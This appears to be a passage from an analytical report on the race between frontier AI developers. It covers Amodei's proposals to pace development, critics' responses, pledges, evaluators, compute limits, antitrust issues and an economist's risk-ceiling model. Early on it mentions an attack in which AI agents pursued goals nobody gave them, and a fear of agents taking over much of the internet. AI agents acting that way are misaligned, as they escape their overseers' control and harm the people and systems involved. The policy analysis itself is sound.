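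Competitors kept releasing models. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a hostile account of Anthropic's announcement, counts four new frontier models from Google between mid-October and November 18. If Anthropic is two weeks ahead of the next developer, a six-week delay by Anthropic postpones the first arrival of a new capability by two weeks. If Anthropic is behind, its delay does not directly affect when the capability first arrives. Amodei considers six weeks very substantial because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

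### The proposals to pace the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, Anthropic's chief executive called on the whole industry to slow down. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that the attack on Hugging Face showed how a group of agents could pursue goals nobody had given them. He feared that a more capable group could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. The essay links to an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*.

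In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, called for a six-month pause. Amodei thinks a pause would not have made sense then because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He argues that researchers can learn from today's models, so another year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as its employees. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

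The heads of the main American rivals responded favorably to the plan. Altman agreed about pacing and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, while Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the whole plan. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. President Trump refused to slow down because "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold China back.

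Some opponents think the plan serves Anthropic. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that only rich, established companies could afford to follow the new rules, so the rules would protect them from start-ups. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects in the Freedom Bunker article that Amodei doesn't say who would control the regulators. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition pushes companies to take risks, but he doesn't want the company winning the race to set the pace.

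Others consider the plan too weak. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed legislation instead in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the November essay that announced the training delay.

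The same essay defends Anthropic's decision to compete at the frontier. Amodei says that its safety practices attract good staff and that competitors copy these practices to keep up. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He thinks the harm outweighs the benefit because even Anthropic's standards are far too low. The race models assume that every developer is equally willing to trade safety for speed, so they do not settle the dispute.

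### Pledges, terms and limits

One way for developers to stop racing each other is to sign a pledge that takes effect only when enough others have signed it. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic took this position in June 2026, favouring a pause if several well-resourced developers in several countries stopped under the same conditions. Such a pledge does not bind a developer if the others stay out, so no developer need fear being the only one to stop.

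In the version of the two-developer game where each side loses 50 in a disaster, the pledge solves the problem, because neither wants to hurry once the other is careful. In the original version, each still gains by breaking the pledge, so somebody has to check compliance. Setting the threshold for the pledge to take effect is also a problem, because any one developer can block the pause if all must sign, and those left out can race ahead if most are enough. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* adds that somebody must decide what starts the pause, what ends it and who oversees it. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, doubts that Anthropic meant the offer seriously.

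Funders could write safety conditions into their contracts. Lenders who release money in stages, as in Anthropic's June 2026 chip lease, could require an independent safety report before each payment. But a developer with a choice of lenders would go to one that didn't require a report. If a lender had to lower its interest rate by half a percentage point to win the business with this condition, it would give up about $170 million a year on a $34.5 billion loan. The lender also depends on the developer's revenue, so withholding money after a failed safety test makes the developer less likely to repay what it already owes.

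Developers have less reason to race if the winner must share the prize, for example through a windfall clause, which is a promise to give away part of any extraordinary profit. Suppose the winner in the two-developer game has to give 20 of its 100 to the loser. Hurrying against a careful rival is then worth 48 instead of 60, which is less than the 54 from being careful. An investor that owns shares in both developers also has less reason to favor a race, because it gains less when one beats the other. But the developer most likely to win has the least reason to agree to share.

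Outside evaluators can check whether a company keeps its promises. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. But the evaluators may not be independent. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic pays one evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years, and that a co-founder of one of the funders of another evaluator, METR, now works at Anthropic. Evaluators also need either the power to stop a training run or someone with that power who will act on their reports. Armstrong and colleagues' model implies that publishing how capable each developer's systems are could make the race more dangerous, so it may be better for evaluators to publish only what they learn about safety.

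Limits on compute or its use would act more directly. Amodei wants the law to require a 60-to-90-day wait before a new frontier model may be used to help build a more capable one. Anthropic already waits 14 days, except for safety work. With a 90-day wait, AI could help build its next version only about four times a year, even if it could otherwise do so every week.

Such a rule is hard to enforce. The New Indian Express notes that the arms treaty Amodei takes as his model limited missiles, which satellites could count. From outside, a data center training a new model looks the same as one answering customers. Inspectors inside the company could tell the difference, but only in countries that admitted them. The column also argues that a laggard stops racing when it fears a catastrophe, and that cutting off its chips does not have the same effect.

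### Competition law and government

Developers that agree to slow down may break the law. American competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, because customers then get less and pay more. Companies that agreed to postpone their next models would risk an antitrust charge, even if safety was their only motive.

Amodei admits that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging", and The New Indian Express reports that his plan calls for an exemption from competition rules. Lawyers are already advising on the problem, for example in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026). A company can generally decide alone to delay its own model, and rivals can usually share information about security flaws. A joint limit on training compute is much riskier because compute largely determines what each company can sell.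 A conditional pledge carries the same risk because it only works if rivals agree. Investors who own shares in several developers and ask them all to slow down could face similar antitrust questions.

A law that requires every developer to slow down avoids the problem of rivals making agreements with each other, and it also binds developers that would never sign a pledge. OpenAI said in June that democratic governments should decide the pace of AI, not private companies acting alone, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But American law does not bind Chinese developers, and the president opposes slowing down. The White House has so far secured only a voluntary accord, under which the companies promise controls and outside audits.

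### A ceiling on risk and a deadline on delay

A government that limited the pace of AI development would probably want to promise that the danger will stay below some level and that a foreign rival will not take the lead in the meantime. Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, asks in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* when a government can keep both promises.

In Gan's model, a developer divides its compute among customers, research on capabilities and research on safety. The danger at any moment is:

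danger per month = (danger of running the current model + danger of advancing) × e^(−S)

S is the stock of safety knowledge, and each addition of 0.69 halves the danger. The danger of advancing is proportional to the speed of progress, so slower progress does not reduce the total danger of advancing. Slower progress also means each model runs longer before a better one replaces it, so without safety knowledge it makes a catastrophe more likely.

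Most of the numbers are the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements. At full speed, going from an automated coder to AI that beats top experts at nearly every mental task takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rival would need about a year to catch up, so no milestone may arrive more than 12 months late. The ceiling on danger is 0.0492 a month for three companies together. Compute doubles every six months, and a developer normally gives 50% of it to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers.

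Without any safety knowledge, the danger of running the final model would be 2.82 a month, so a catastrophe would come after about 11 days on average. Getting this below the ceiling takes a certain amount of knowledge:

ln(2.82 ÷ 0.0492) ≈ 4.05

If the developer puts all its compute into safety, it gains about 0.236 a month and needs 17.2 months. It has 30 months, the normal 18 plus 12 of delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes (17.2 ÷ 30), no policy will allow both promises to be kept.

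Gan then looks for a policy that works, and considers one in which the developer spends the first year entirely on safety research, then follows the path it would have taken at full speed, one year late. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only 12.5% of it instead of 50%, and the rest goes to safety. This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. Between 57% and 69%, the answer is unknown.

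| Policy | Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe | Value lost to customers over five years | Over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | As assumed | 75% | None | None |
| 12 months of safety research, then all spare compute on safety | 69% of the assumed level | 8% | 13% | All |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then 40% of compute on safety | As assumed | 8% | 4.1% | About half |

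The main result is that a government can promise both things only if it has evidence that safety research achieves at least a minimum amount, and nobody has measured how much it achieves. If safety research achieves nothing, a rule that slows development by reserving compute for customers and safety raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points in the same scenario. Amodei's case for slowing down also depends on how much safety research achieves.

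Gan assumes that serving customers takes 45% of a developer's compute, but in Anthropic's accounts it took only about 27% of the compute bill in the first half of 2026. Safety research is also hard to distinguish from capability research, so a developer could meet a safety quota by relabelling its work. In the model, shifting all compute to safety multiplies safety's share by 20 but speeds up learning by a factor of only 2.7. If extra compute speeds up safety research more than this, both promises are easier to keep.

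In the model, compute growth also does not depend on what the developer earns. Under the strictest policy in the table, customers get nothing for 30 months. At its present average rate, Anthropic would owe about $175 billion over that period. It could perhaps pay this from its cash and credit, but OpenAI almost certainly could not pay bills that large. The policy also requires compute to quadruple in the first year, which investors and lenders would have to fund while the developer had no customers. If they refused and compute stayed flat that year, capability research would again need half of the developer's compute, leaving much less for safety.
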